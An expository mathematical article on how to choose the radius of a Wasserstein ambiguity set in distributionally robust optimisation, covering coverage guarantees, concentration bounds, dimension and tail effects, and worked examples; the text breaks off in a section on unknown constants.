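# Choosing the Radius of a Wasserstein Ambiguity Set

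## What a Wasserstein ambiguity set is and what its radius does

A Wasserstein ambiguity set is a collection of probability distributions within a fixed distance, the radius, of an observed dataset. It is used by people who must make a decision but know the relevant probabilities only through a limited number of past observations. They choose the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over the set, rather than treating the data as an exact picture of the future. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) repeats the common view that Herbert Scarf pioneered the approach in 1958. Scarf studied a newsvendor, a seller who must order stock before learning the demand, in the case where only the mean and variance of demand are known.

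The user must choose the radius, which determines how cautious the decision is and what the user can guarantee about the decision's loss.

### The problem with trusting the sample

The decision is x, the uncertain quantities form a vector ξ of m numbers, and the resulting cost is h(x, ξ). If we knew the true distribution P of ξ, we would choose x to minimise the expected cost E_P[h(x, ξ)]. A decision's expected cost under P is its out-of-sample performance, meaning its average cost on new data, so lower is better.

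In practice P is unknown, and the decision maker has N independent samples from it. The obvious substitute for P is the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each sample. Minimising the average cost over the samples is called the sample-average approximation (SAA).

The rest of this section uses the example of a factory that needs one unit of electricity. It can buy a share x on the spot market at an uncertain price ξ and the rest under a contract at a fixed price of 10, so its cost is xξ + 10(1 − x). It has four past spot prices, 6, 8, 9 and 13, which it treats as independent draws. Their average is 9, below the contract price of 10, so under SAA the factory buys everything on the spot market, at an estimated expected cost of 9.

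The optimal cost that SAA reports is likely to be too low. For a decision fixed in advance, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the true expected cost. But SAA uses the sample averages to choose the decision, which favours decisions that happened to do well in the sample. Suppose two suppliers both have a true expected cost of 10, and each one's sample average is 9 or 11 with equal probability, independently of the other. The smaller of the two averages is 9 three times out of four, so the reported optimum averages 9.5, while the buyer's true expected cost is 10 with either supplier.

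The general argument is as short. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a tutorial on the method, note that the expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values:

E[min over x of the sample average] ≤ min over x of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

So the reported cost is on average lower than the best achievable cost, and the decision SAA picks cannot beat that best cost. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimiser's curse. It is known as optimisation bias in stochastic programming and overfitting in machine learning.

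Under mild conditions, the SAA solution converges to the true optimum as N grows, but this is little help to someone who has only thirty observations and can't get more.

DRO changes the problem instead of the estimate. It solves

Ĵ = min over x of max over Q in the ambiguity set of E_Q[h(x, ξ)],

where Q ranges over all the candidate distributions. Early DRO models defined the set by moments, for example all distributions with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share those moments, so such a set stays large however much data comes in. A set defined as a neighbourhood of the empirical distribution does not have this problem, because the user can shrink it as N grows. It does require a way to measure the distance between two distributions.

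### The Wasserstein distance

Picture each distribution as a pile of earth with total mass 1. A transport plan specifies how much mass to move from each place in the first pile to each place in the second, so that the first pile ends up in the shape of the second. Moving mass costs its amount times the distance it travels. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(Q₁, Q₂) = min over plans Π of the average of ‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖ under Π.

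Formally, a plan is a joint distribution of ξ₁ and ξ₂ whose marginals are Q₁ and Q₂. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for whichever norm the user picks to measure distance between outcomes. (A type-p version averages the p-th power of the distance and then takes the p-th root. Everything here uses p = 1.)

One distribution puts weight 1/4 on each of the four spot prices 6, 8, 9 and 13, and another puts weight 1/4 on each of 7, 8, 11 and 14. One plan for turning the first into the second moves 6 to 7, leaves 8 where it is, moves 9 to 11 and moves 13 to 14. The average distance moved is (1 + 0 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1. If the plan instead sends 6 to 14 and 13 to 7, the average is (8 + 0 + 2 + 6)/4 = 4. On a line, matching the points in sorted order always gives the smallest average, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.

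There is a second way to reach the same number, due to Kantorovich and Rubinstein. Consider every function f whose slope is at most 1, meaning that |f(ξ) − f(ξ′)| ≤ ‖ξ − ξ′‖ for all pairs of points. The Wasserstein distance equals the largest gap that any such function can show between its two expected values:

W(Q₁, Q₂) = max over f with slope at most 1 of (E_Q₁[f] − E_Q₂[f]).

In the example, f(ξ) = ξ gives a gap of 1, since the means are 10 and 9. A function's gap can never exceed a plan's transport cost, so if the two are equal, both the function and the plan are optimal.

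The distance can be positive even when the means are equal. Moving the outer prices apart, to 5, 8, 9 and 14, leaves the mean at 9, but the distance from the original prices is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The change shows up in the average of f(ξ) = |ξ − 8.5|, which rises from 2 to 2.5.

The mass at a single price can also be split. Moving a tenth of the weight on the price 13, which is 1/40 of the total, up by 40 to a price of 53 gives a Wasserstein distance of 40/40 = 1. A distribution with this small probability of a price spike is therefore as far from the data as one with every price shifted by 1. This trade-off between how much probability moves and how far it moves explains much of how these ambiguity sets behave.

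### The ball and its guarantee

The ambiguity set is the ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution, meaning all distributions Q whose Wasserstein distance from it is at most ε. At ε = 0, the set contains only the empirical distribution, and DRO reduces to SAA. The radius has the same units as the data, so a user who converts prices from euros to cents must multiply ε by 100.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, say that a good ambiguity set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would lead to overly conservative decisions. They also interpret the Wasserstein ball as the set of distributions that would pass a goodness-of-fit test on the data, with the Wasserstein distance as the test statistic and the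 radius ε as the threshold.

Coverage is the probability, over random datasets, that the ball contains P. The certificate Ĵ is the optimal worst-case cost, which the user reports as an upper bound on the expected cost of the chosen decision x̂ under P. Reliability is the probability, also over random datasets, that this bound holds, meaning that Ĵ ≥ E_P[h(x̂, ξ)].

If coverage is at least 1 − β, then reliability is at least 1 − β too. The proof takes two lines:

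1. Whenever P is in the ball, E_P[h(x̂, ξ)] ≤ max over Q in the ball of E_Q[h(x̂, ξ)] = Ĵ, because P is one of the distributions over which the maximum runs.
2. P is in the ball with probability at least 1 − β, so the inequality holds with at least that probability.

Line 1 holds for any decision, because once the ball contains P, the worst-case cost bounds the true cost of every x at the same time. This includes an x picked after a long search through the data, so DRO avoids the optimiser's curse. The proof also doesn't require the ball to be centred on the empirical distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) builds on this point: the argument requires calibrated coverage, and a different centre will do if the user can establish coverage for it.

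The certificate can be valid even when the ball does not contain the true distribution P. Coverage requires the whole distribution to be close to the data, while the certificate only has to exceed a single number, the true expected cost. Suppose spot prices are uniform between 0 and 18. Their mean is 9, the same as the sample average, but the Wasserstein distance from the four observed prices to this distribution is about 2.56, so a ball of radius 0.5 is far too small to contain P. The factory still buys on the spot market, and its certificate of 9.5 exceeds its true expected cost of 9.

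Coverage can be zero even when reliability is well above zero. Suppose a factory must buy on the spot market, where the price distribution P is continuous and symmetric around its mean. At ε = 0 the ball never contains P, so coverage is 0%, but reliability is 50% because the sample average is at or above the true mean half the time.

A radius ε large enough for coverage is sufficient for a reliable certificate, but it may be much larger than necessary. The next section uses concentration inequalities to derive a radius that guarantees coverage when the tails of P are light enough.

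### Why not a Kullback-Leibler ball?

Many robust models instead use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The KL divergence of Q from the empirical distribution is finite only if Q puts no probability where the empirical distribution puts none. Every distribution in a KL ball around the empirical distribution therefore puts all its probability on the N observed points. In the price example, the ball contains distributions that give the four observed prices different weights, but none in which the price might be 10.

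A continuous distribution gives probability zero to any finite set of points. Its KL divergence from the empirical distribution is therefore almost surely infinite, so the ball excludes it at any finite radius. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence still excludes continuous distributions. The resulting set allows mass away from the samples, but every distribution in it must also put positive probability on each observed point.

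A Wasserstein ball of positive radius has no such restriction, because spreading each sample's mass over a small neighbourhood moves it only a short distance. The ball also includes distributions that give a small probability to an event absent from the data, like the price spike above. A KL ball around the data excludes all such distributions.

Divergence-based sets are still useful. If ξ can take only finitely many values, they can cover P. Even for continuous data, they can give good certificates without covering P. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues describes Henry Lam's result on the swapped version, which shows that with a radius proportional to 1/N, its worst-case cost gives the least conservative upper confidence bound in the limit of large samples. The two-line proof does not apply to these sets when the data are continuous, so their guarantees need a different argument.

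### What each unit of radius costs

The worst-case cost is a maximum over the infinitely many distributions in the ball, but it is often much easier to compute than the Wasserstein distance itself, which is intractable even between a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube and a distribution on two points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for many cost functions the worst-case cost reduces to a finite convex program, whose computational complexity does not depend on ε. In one important case, there is a formula for the worst-case cost.

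Suppose the cost is convex in ξ and ξ can take any value in m-dimensional space. Let κ(x) be the steepest slope of the cost as ξ varies, for a given decision x. Then

worst-case cost of x = sample average of h(x, ξ) + ε · κ(x).

The upper bound follows from the dual form of the distance. If the cost has slope at most κ, dividing it by κ gives a function with slope at most 1. The expected value of that function differs by at most ε between the center of the ball and any other distribution in it, so the expected cost differs by at most κε. This bound holds whether or not the cost is convex.

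The other half requires distributions whose expected cost comes arbitrarily close to the bound. Moving a fraction 1/n of one sample's weight (a mass of 1/(nN)) a distance εnN in the steepest direction gives a transport cost of exactly ε. As n grows, a smaller mass moves farther, and because a convex function keeps its steepest slope far out, the expected cost rises by an amount that approaches κε.

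The worst case can be approached but never reached. For example, with a single sample at 0, the cost might be max{0, ξ − 1}, which has slope at most 1. Moving probability 1/n from 0 to the point εn gives an expected cost of ε − 1/n once n is large enough. This tends to ε as n grows, but no distribution in the ball attains it.

The formula needs both conditions. If ξ in this last example cannot exceed 2, the worst distribution puts probability ε/2 on the point 2 (when ε is below 2), for an expected cost of ε/2. The formula then gives only an upper bound, here twice the true worst case. If the cost is instead ξ², its slope has no limit. Moving probability ε/ρ from 0 to ρ shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of ε and adds ερ to the expected cost, which grows without bound as ρ does. For such costs, any positive radius makes the type-1 worst case infinite.

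The formula is a form of regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss to prevent overfitting. The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues shows that, for several standard classifiers, including logistic regression, DRO is the same problem as minimising the average training loss plus ε times a norm of the weights, provided the adversary can perturb the inputs but not the labels. In that setting, choosing ε means choosing the regularisation weight.

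### Too small and too large

For the factory, spot prices can be negative and the cost is linear in ξ with slope x, so the formula applies. The worst-case cost of buying a share x on the spot market is

9x + 10(1 − x) + εx = 10 − (1 − ε)x.

If ε is below 1, the best choice is x = 1 and the certificate is 9 + ε. If ε is above 1, the factory signs the contract for everything and the certificate is 10. The table compares four radii under two possible values of the true mean spot price.

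| Radius ε | Decision | Certificate | True cost if the mean price is 9.6 | True cost if the mean price is 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SAA) | all spot | 9.0 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | all spot | 9.3 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | all spot | 9.8 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | all contract | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a true mean of 9.6, radii of 0 and 0.3 lead to the right decision but a false certificate. At 0.8, the decision is right and the certificate is true. At 1.5, the certificate is still true, but the factory pays 0.4 more than it needs to. With a true mean of 10.5, a radius of 1.5 gives the right decision and a true certificate, and the smaller radii give neither. The factory can't tell from the four observed prices which true mean it faces.

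Sometimes the radius has no effect on the decision. If a newsvendor loses 3 for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each unsold unit, the steepest slope of the loss with respect to demand is 3, whatever the order size. The penalty 3ε is therefore the same for every order, so DRO and SAA choose the same order, and a larger radius only raises the certificate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why SAA does surprisingly well on such problems. A decision that doesn't change with ε may therefore reflect a constant penalty rather than robustness.

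In most problems the decision shifts gradually as the radius ε grows. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated an investor choosing among ten assets whose risk rose with their average return. The investor minimised the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. For this objective, with their choice of norm, the steepest slope is 51 times the largest portfolio weight. A radius of 0.01 therefore adds 0.51 to the worst-case objective of a portfolio held entirely in one asset, but only 0.051 to that of an equal split. As ε grows, this penalty outweighs the data on returns, and the optimal portfolio becomes the equal split.

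They ran the experiment with 30, 300 and 3,000 samples, repeating it 200 times. In each case, out-of-sample performance improved as the radius rose from zero to a critical value, then got worse. Reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it climbed steeply towards 1 near the same critical value. If this held generally, the radius with the best performance would also come with a nearly reliable certificate. But they could not prove that it does, and the evidence comes from one stylised market with normally distributed returns.

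Experiments in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026), which tested radii from 0.0001 to 1 with 10, 100 and 500 samples, suggest a sharper trade-off. The smallest radius gave portfolios that performed much like those from SAA. Small to moderate radii did best out of sample, while larger ones were more reliable. At large radii, more data helped little because the portfolio depended mostly on the worst possible returns. An investor who wants the best average result may therefore want a different radius from one who needs a reliable bound, even with the same data.

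Neither investor can compute the ideal radius directly, because out-of-sample performance depends on the unknown P. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), users mostly pick the radius by validation or treat it as a tuning parameter rather than calculate it from a formula.

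## From a confidence level and a sample size to a radius

To choose a radius by formula, we need to know how far an empirical distribution is likely to be from the distribution that generated it. A concentration inequality bounds the probability that the distance between them exceeds a given value. If we fix that bound and solve for the value, we get a radius.

Most radii of this kind are derived from an inequality that Fournier and Guillin proved for all dimensions and several kinds of tail in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013). Kuhn and colleagues call it the foundation for finite-sample guarantees in Wasserstein DRO in their 2024 survey, and *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* still starts from it.

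### The theorem

The theorem needs an assumption about the tails of P, because a few samples can't reveal rare but enormous outcomes. The light-tail condition requires that

A = E_P[exp(‖ξ‖^a)]

is finite for some exponent a above 1. Bounded data always satisfy it. The normal distribution satisfies it with a = 1.5, for example. The exponential distribution does not, because its density falls like exp(−ξ), which is too slow to offset the growth of exp(ξ^a).

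Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the theorem in the following form. Let P̂ be the empirical distribution of N independent samples, and let m be any dimension other than 2. Then the probability that W(P, P̂) ≥ ε is at most

- c1·exp(−c2·N·ε^max(m,2)) if ε ≤ 1,
- c1·exp(−c2·N·ε^a) if ε > 1.

The positive constants c1 and c2 depend only on a, A and m, so the same pair works for every distribution with the same tail constants. The next section discusses their values. The bound holds for every N, whereas a central limit theorem describes only the limit of large samples.

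The dimension controls the bound for small distances, and the tail controls it for large ones. Fournier and Guillin explain the tail's role by arguing that, very roughly, the Wasserstein distance should behave like the sample mean of ‖ξ‖. The known bounds for large deviations of a sample mean have the same exponent a.

### Solving for the radius

Write k for max(m, 2). To find the radius for a permitted failure probability β, set the bound equal to β and solve:

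1. c1·exp(−c2·N·ε^k) = β.
2. Divide by c1 and take logarithms: c2·N·ε^k = log(c1/β).
3. Divide by c2·N and take the k-th root: ε = (log(c1/β) / (c2·N))^(1/k).

This uses the bound for ε up to 1, so it is valid only if the answer is at most 1. That happens when N is at least N* = log(c1/β)/c2. With fewer samples, the same steps apply with a in place of k. The whole formula is then

- ε = (N*/N)^(1/k) if N ≥ N*,
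- ε = (N*/N)^(1/a) if N < N*.

Both lines give ε = 1 at N = N*.

Suppose, for illustration, that c1 = 2, c2 = 1 and β = 5%. Then N* = log 40 ≈ 3.7, so the first line applies to any dataset with at least four samples. With 1,000 samples, the radius is 0.061 at m = 1, 0.15 at m = 3 and 0.57 at m = 10. If c2 were 0.001 instead, N* would be about 3,700. The second line would then apply to the same 1,000 samples, and with a = 1.5 the radius would be about 2.4.

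The switch at ε = 1 depends on the units of the data, so it has no deeper meaning. Recording prices in cents rather than euros makes A far larger, which changes c1 and c2 and moves N*.

With this radius, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β. By the proof in the previous section, the certificate is then at least the decision's true expected cost, also with probability at least 1 − β. This is Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's finite-sample guarantee. The choice of ε does not depend on the cost function h, so the same radius can be used for every decision problem with the same data.

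The formula also depends on the dataset only through its size. A user who knew the tail constants could therefore compute ε before collecting any data. The drawback is that a tightly clustered sample gets the same radius as a widely scattered one of the same size.

### What more data and more confidence buy

Once N is above N*, the radius is proportional to N^(−1/k), so halving it takes 2^k times as much data. β has a much weaker effect because it enters through a logarithm and then a k-th root. With c1 = 2, lowering β from 5% to 0.1% raises log(c1/β) from 3.69 to 7.60, a factor of 2.06. The radius therefore grows by a factor of 2.06^(1/2) ≈ 1.44 at m = 1, and by 2.06^(1/10) ≈ 1.075 at m = 10.

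| Dimension m | Data needed to halve ε | ε after collecting ten times the data | Rise in ε when β falls from 5% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 32% of its old value | 44% |
| 3 | 8 times | 46% | 27% |
| 5 | 32 times | 63% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 79% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times | 89% | 3.7% |

The last column depends on c1. The value 2 appears in a bound that *Simple bounds for the convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (Boissard, 2011) gives for one-dimensional data in an interval of length 1. A larger c1 makes β matter even less. For bounded data in any dimension, *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* (Dedecker, Fischer and Michel, 2026) proves a bound with c1 = e² ≈ 7.4. With that value, the rise would be 34% at m = 1 and 6% at m = 10.

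An investor with ten assets and 1,000 daily returns has about four years of data. Halving the radius would take about a million daily returns, or roughly 4,000 years of trading. But lowering the permitted failure probability β from 5% to 0.1% would make the ball only slightly larger. In high dimensions, a user who relies on this formula therefore has little reason to accept a large β.

In the formula, m is the number of uncertain quantities, not the number of decision variables. If a retailer sets a thousand parameters in response to one uncertain demand, m is still 1.

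For bounded data in high dimensions, raising the confidence level enlarges the radius even less than the table suggests. *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (Boissard and Le Gouic, 2011) separates the average distance between P and P̂ from the variation around that average. The average falls more slowly with N in higher dimensions, but the variation does not, because replacing one sample moves only 1/N of the mass, and no farther than the diameter of the set containing the data. Dedecker and colleagues cite a similar result by Weed and Bach, which shows that the distance concentrates around its mean with Gaussian-like tails.

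Ignoring constants, the average distance at m = 10 and N = 1,000 is of order 1,000^(−1/10) ≈ 0.5, while the variation is of order 1,000^(−1/2) ≈ 0.03. Nearly all of the radius therefore covers the average distance, which does not depend on β.

This also means the theorem can greatly overstate the failure probability of a fixed radius when N is large. Boissard compares such bounds with Sanov's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of an unusual empirical distribution falls as N grows. For a class of distributions that includes all bounded ones, the failure probability decays exponentially, with an exponent at least proportional to N·ε² in the limit of large N, whatever the dimension. At ε = 0.5 and m = 10, the earlier theorem has ε^10 ≈ 0.001 in place of ε² = 0.25.

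### Where the rate comes from

The proof compares P and P̂ on a grid of cubes, then on successively finer grids. Dereich, Scheutzow and Schottstedt (2011), in *Constructive quantization*, used this method to bound the average distance in three or more dimensions. Fournier and Guillin simplified it slightly, extended it to all dimensions and derived failure probabilities from it.

Suppose first that all the data lie in one cube. Cut it into 2^m smaller cubes by halving every side, then cut each of those in the same way. At level ℓ there are 2^(mℓ) cubes, with sides 2^ℓ times shorter than the original. We can now turn P into P̂ from the top down. First move mass between the level-1 cubes until each holds the share that P̂ gives it. Then, inside each of these cubes, move mass between its sub-cubes, and continue to ever finer levels. Mass that moves at level ℓ stays within a single cube of the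 level above, so it travels a distance of order 2^(−ℓ) at most. Adding up the levels gives

W(P, P̂) ≤ C · Σ over ℓ of 2^(−ℓ) · Σ over cubes F at level ℓ of |P(F) − P̂(F)|,

where C depends only on m. This plan is usually not the cheapest one, but any plan gives an upper bound on the distance.

The difficult transport problem has now become a matter of counting samples in cubes. The number of samples in a cube F follows a binomial distribution, so the gap |P(F) − P̂(F)| is on average at most √(P(F)/N). Summing over all the cubes at level ℓ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives at most √(2^(mℓ)/N). The sum can't exceed 2 either, since both distributions have total mass 1. Level ℓ therefore contributes at most about

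2^(−ℓ) · min(2, 2^(mℓ/2)/√N).

What happens next depends on the dimension:

- At m = 1, the contributions shrink by a factor of √2 per level. The coarsest cubes dominate, and the total is of order N^(−1/2).
- At m = 2, every level contributes about N^(−1/2) until there are as many cubes as samples. The number of such levels is proportional to log N, so the total is of order N^(−1/2)·log N.
- From m = 3 up, the contributions grow with each level until there are about N cubes, and shrink after that. The largest comes from the level where 2^(mℓ) = N. The cubes there have sides of order N^(−1/m), which is also the order of the total.

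At m = 10, halving each side once produces 1,024 cubes. A dataset of 1,000 samples then averages less than one sample per cube, so it contains almost no information about finer detail.

To get a failure probability rather than an average, Fournier and Guillin bound the chance of a large discrepancy at each level and add up these bounds. The counts in different cubes are not independent, because they must sum to N, so the proof first lets the sample size be random, with a Poisson distribution of mean N. This makes the counts independent, and a later step returns to a fixed sample size. Controlling 2^(mℓ) cubes at once multiplies the probability bound by about exp(2^(mℓ)). Cubes much smaller than ε don't matter, so the largest relevant level has about ε^(−m) cubes. The bound is useful only if N is large compared with that number, which means N·ε^m must be large. This quantity appears in the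 theorem's exponent when m is at least 3.

For unbounded data, Fournier and Guillin surround a central cube with shells, each reaching twice as far out as the one before. P and P̂ may assign different mass to a shell, and each unit of mass moved to correct this adds at most about 2^n to the Wasserstein distance in the n-th shell. P and P̂ may also distribute the mass differently within the shell. To bound this second difference, Fournier and Guillin rescale the shell to a standard size and apply the result for bounded data to the samples that landed in it. Under the light-tail condition, the mass of the n-th shell is at most of order exp(−2^((n−1)a)), which falls so fast that the outer shells add little.

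The average distance equals the integral of the failure probability over all ε. Fournier and Guillin check their bound by integrating it, which recovers the rates for the average that they derived separately. Integrating an earlier inequality by Bolley, Guillin and Villani does not recover these rates, because it covers only fairly large values of ε.

### Why a better proof would not help much

Fournier and Guillin give examples in which the distance is this large, so no alternative to dividing the data into cubes would prove a faster rate.

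Let P be uniform on an m-dimensional cube, and divide the cube into N equal small cubes with sides of order N^(−1/m). Each small cube contains none of the N samples with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N. P puts mass 1/N in each empty cube, and all of that mass has to leave the cube to match the sample. A fixed share of it has to travel a distance of order N^(−1/m). On average, about 37% of the small cubes are empty, so the average Wasserstein distance is at least of order N^(−1/m).

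The main problem here is that N points can't fill a high-dimensional space, wherever they are, rather than bad luck in sampling. On the ten-dimensional unit cube with Euclidean distance, a comparison of volumes shows that every set of 1,000 points is at a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.41 from the uniform distribution. A single point at the centre is at a distance of about 0.9. So if P is uniform on this cube, a ball of radius 0.4 around 1,000 samples has zero coverage. More generally, Dereich and colleagues show that for distributions with a density in three or more dimensions, the best possible N-point approximation also improves at the rate N^(−1/m), and a random sample is worse only by a constant factor.

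Fournier and Guillin use a different example from the uniform distribution to show why the exponent is max(m, 2) rather than m, which would imply a rate of 1/N in one dimension. Their example puts probability 1/2 on each of two points. If a share Z of the sample falls on one point, the Wasserstein distance is |Z − 1/2| times the distance between the points. The average of |Z − 1/2| is about 0.4/√N, or 0.04 for 100 samples, so the rate can't be faster than N^(−1/2) in general, even at m = 1. The same argument works for any distribution, however smooth, whose mass lies in two separate regions, since the sample will usually put slightly too much weight on one of them.

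The two-point example also shows that high dimension doesn't always slow convergence, since two points in ten-dimensional space still give a rate of N^(−1/2). The theorem covers every distribution with the given tail constants, so its rate has to allow for data that spread out in all m directions.

Dedecker and colleagues replace m by the covering dimension of a set known to contain the data. A set has covering dimension α if the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover it grows no faster than δ^(−α) as δ shrinks. For example, if the prices of ten bonds are smooth functions of three interest-rate factors, the possible price vectors lie on a three-dimensional surface. Halving the ambiguity radius then takes 8 times the data instead of 1,024. But the user has to know that the data lie on such a surface, and independent noise in each price would restore the full ten dimensions. The paper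 also leaves the constants unspecified, so its better rate does not yet give a numerical radius.

All these lower bounds concern the distance between P and P̂, so they limit any method that requires coverage, but not the certificate itself. According to the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, the smallest radius that keeps the certificate valid often shrinks much faster, with no curse of dimensionality. A later section covers radii that exploit this.

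### Two dimensions and heavier tails

The form that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use leaves out m = 2, where every level of cubes contributes equally. For this case, the theorem of Fournier and Guillin replaces ε² in the exponent by (ε/log(2 + 1/ε))². There is no neat formula for the radius, but a user can solve

ε / log(2 + 1/ε) = √(log(c1/β) / (c2·N))

numerically. With the illustrative constants from before (c1 = 2, c2 = 1, β = 5% and N = 1,000), the right-hand side is 0.061 and the solution is ε ≈ 0.136. The logarithm more than doubles the radius.

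Part of this penalty is unavoidable. Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády showed that for a uniform distribution on a square, the distance is typically of order √(log N / N), which is larger than N^(−1/2). Fournier and Guillin's bound on the average distance has log N instead of √(log N), and they did not know whether the gap could be closed for all distributions.

Heavier tails change the formula more seriously. Fournier and Guillin also treat distributions that have only finitely many finite moments. Suppose that the expectation of ‖ξ‖^q is finite for some q above 2. Then for any exponent r slightly below q, the failure probability is at most the same exponential term as before (for ε up to 1) plus

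C·N·(N·ε)^(−r).

To keep the total below β, a user can make each of the two terms at most β/2 and take the larger of the resulting radii. The radius from the new term is

ε = (2C/β)^(1/r) · N^(−(r−1)/r).

As N grows with β fixed, this radius shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), so the ordinary formula eventually gives the larger radius. But its dependence on β is no longer logarithmic, so for such data high confidence requires a much larger radius in every dimension. If q is 4, lowering β from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the radius by about 50^(1/4) ≈ 2.7.

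The extra term is needed because a single distant sample can shift the empirical distribution by about ε on its own. Each sample carries weight 1/N, so this happens when one lands at a distance of about N·ε from the rest. When the probability of an outcome beyond distance t falls like t^(−q), the chance that at least one of N samples lands that far out is about N·(N·ε)^(−q). The extra term has the same form, apart from its slightly smaller exponent.

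Dedecker and colleagues remove that small loss in the limit. They assume that the probability of an outcome beyond t is at most a constant times t^(−r), for some r above 1. Then, except at two borderline values of r, the failure probability of any fixed radius falls at least as fast as N^(−(r−1)), and the dimension affects only the constant factor.

A heavy enough tail also makes the average distance shrink more slowly. In Fournier and Guillin's example, the density falls like ‖ξ‖^(−q−m), so only moments below q are finite. The probability that no sample lies farther than N^(1/q) from the origin doesn't vanish as N grows. When no sample does, P still puts mass of order 1/N beyond twice that distance, and this mass has to move at least N^(1/q) to reach the nearest sample. The average distance is therefore at least of order N^(−(q−1)/q). At q = 1.5 this is N^(−1/3), which is slower than the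 usual N^(−1/2) in one dimension. At m = 10, where the usual rate is only N^(−1/10), the tail slows the rate only if q is below 10/9.

Distributions such as the exponential, for which the expectation of exp(γ‖ξ‖^α) is finite for some α below 1 and some positive γ, fall between these cases and the light-tailed ones. Fournier and Guillin's extra term for them is of order exp(−c·(N·ε)^α) when ε is above 1, with a slightly smaller exponent for smaller ε. The radius then depends logarithmically on β again, but with the logarithm raised to a power of at least 1/α.

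### What happens as the dataset grows

With β fixed, the radius tends to zero as N grows, so the ball shrinks toward the empirical distribution. We would also like a guarantee that the certificate and the decision approach the best achievable ones.

Let J* be the lowest expected cost that any decision can achieve under P, and let x* be a decision that achieves it. Suppose that the cost of x* has slope at most κ as a function of ξ, and that the ball contains P. By the triangle inequality, every distribution in the ball is then within 2ε of P, so the worst-case cost of x* is at most J* + 2κε. The certificate Ĵ is the lowest worst-case cost over all decisions, so it can't be higher than that. Together with the guarantee from the previous section, this gives

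J* ≤ E_P[h(x̂, ξ)] ≤ Ĵ ≤ J* + 2κε

with probability at least 1 − β. Thus the radius limits both how much the chosen decision x̂ can lose compared with the best one and how far the certificate can overstate the cost.

With a fixed β, however, this argument doesn't rule out that the ball fails to contain P at infinitely many sample sizes, because the permitted chance of failure is β at each one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore let β shrink with N. They require that the probabilities β_N have a finite sum and that the radius ε_N(β_N) still tends to zero. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the first condition means that with probability 1 the ball excludes P at only finitely many sample sizes. The chain of inequalities then holds for all large enough N, and Ĵ converges to J* from above because the radius tends to zero.

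They suggest β_N = exp(−√N). These probabilities add up to about 1.67, so the expected number of sample sizes at which the ball misses P is at most 1.67, even if the data keep arriving for ever. Since log(c1/β_N) = log c1 + √N, the radius becomes

ε = ((log c1 + √N) / (c2·N))^(1/k),

which is roughly proportional to N^(−1/(2k)) for large N. It tends to zero, but the exponent is half of what it was with β fixed. At m = 1, halving the radius now takes about 16 times the data instead of 4.

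Setting β_N = 1/(N+1)² satisfies the same two conditions and lets the radius shrink faster. The sum is finite and log(c1/β_N) grows only like 2·log N, so the rate is nearly the original N^(−1/k). At N = 1,000, m = 1 and c1 = 2, the radius is about twice as large as with a fixed β of 5%, compared with three times for exp(−√N). At m = 10, it is 15% larger with 1/(N+1)² and 24% larger with exp(−√N).

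For bounded data in three or more dimensions, a result by Dedecker and colleagues implies that radii of order (log log N / N)^(1/m) are enough for the ball to contain P at all large N with probability 1. At a million samples, log log N is only 2.6, so containing P at all large N requires a radius only slightly larger than containing it at a single sample size.

The convergence theorem also applies to costs without a maximum slope, as long as they grow at most linearly in ξ and are upper semicontinuous in ξ, meaning they do not jump upwards as ξ moves away from a point. The growth condition rules out the quadratic cost in the previous section.

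Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show what goes wrong otherwise with a cost that is 0 at ξ = 0 and 1 for any larger ξ. A fixed fine for any overflow has this form. If P puts all its probability on 0, every sample is 0 and the true cost is 0. But a ball of any positive radius ε contains the distribution that puts all its probability on ε, where the cost is 1. The certificate is therefore 1 however much data the user collects.

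For the decisions, as well as the certificate, to converge to the optimum, the set of allowed decisions must be closed and the cost must not jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of decisions. Suppose the cost is 0 for x below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up, whatever the value of ξ. The decisions x = (N − 1)/(2N) are optimal for every N, but they converge to 0.5, which is not optimal.

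## Why the constants in the formula are unknown

Computing the radius from the formula requires values for c1 and c2. These constants depend on how heavy the tails of P are, but P is unknown, and a user cannot determine its tails from any amount of data. Even if the tails were known, the proof behind the formula gives values so extreme that the resulting radius is of little use, though better proofs can improve them.

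### How the tails enter the constants

The constants depend on the dimension m, which the user knows, and on the exponent a and the moment A, which the user doesn't. Fournier and Guillin use A to limit how much probability can lie far from the origin. By Markov's inequality,

P(‖ξ‖ ≥ t) ≤ A·exp(−t^a).

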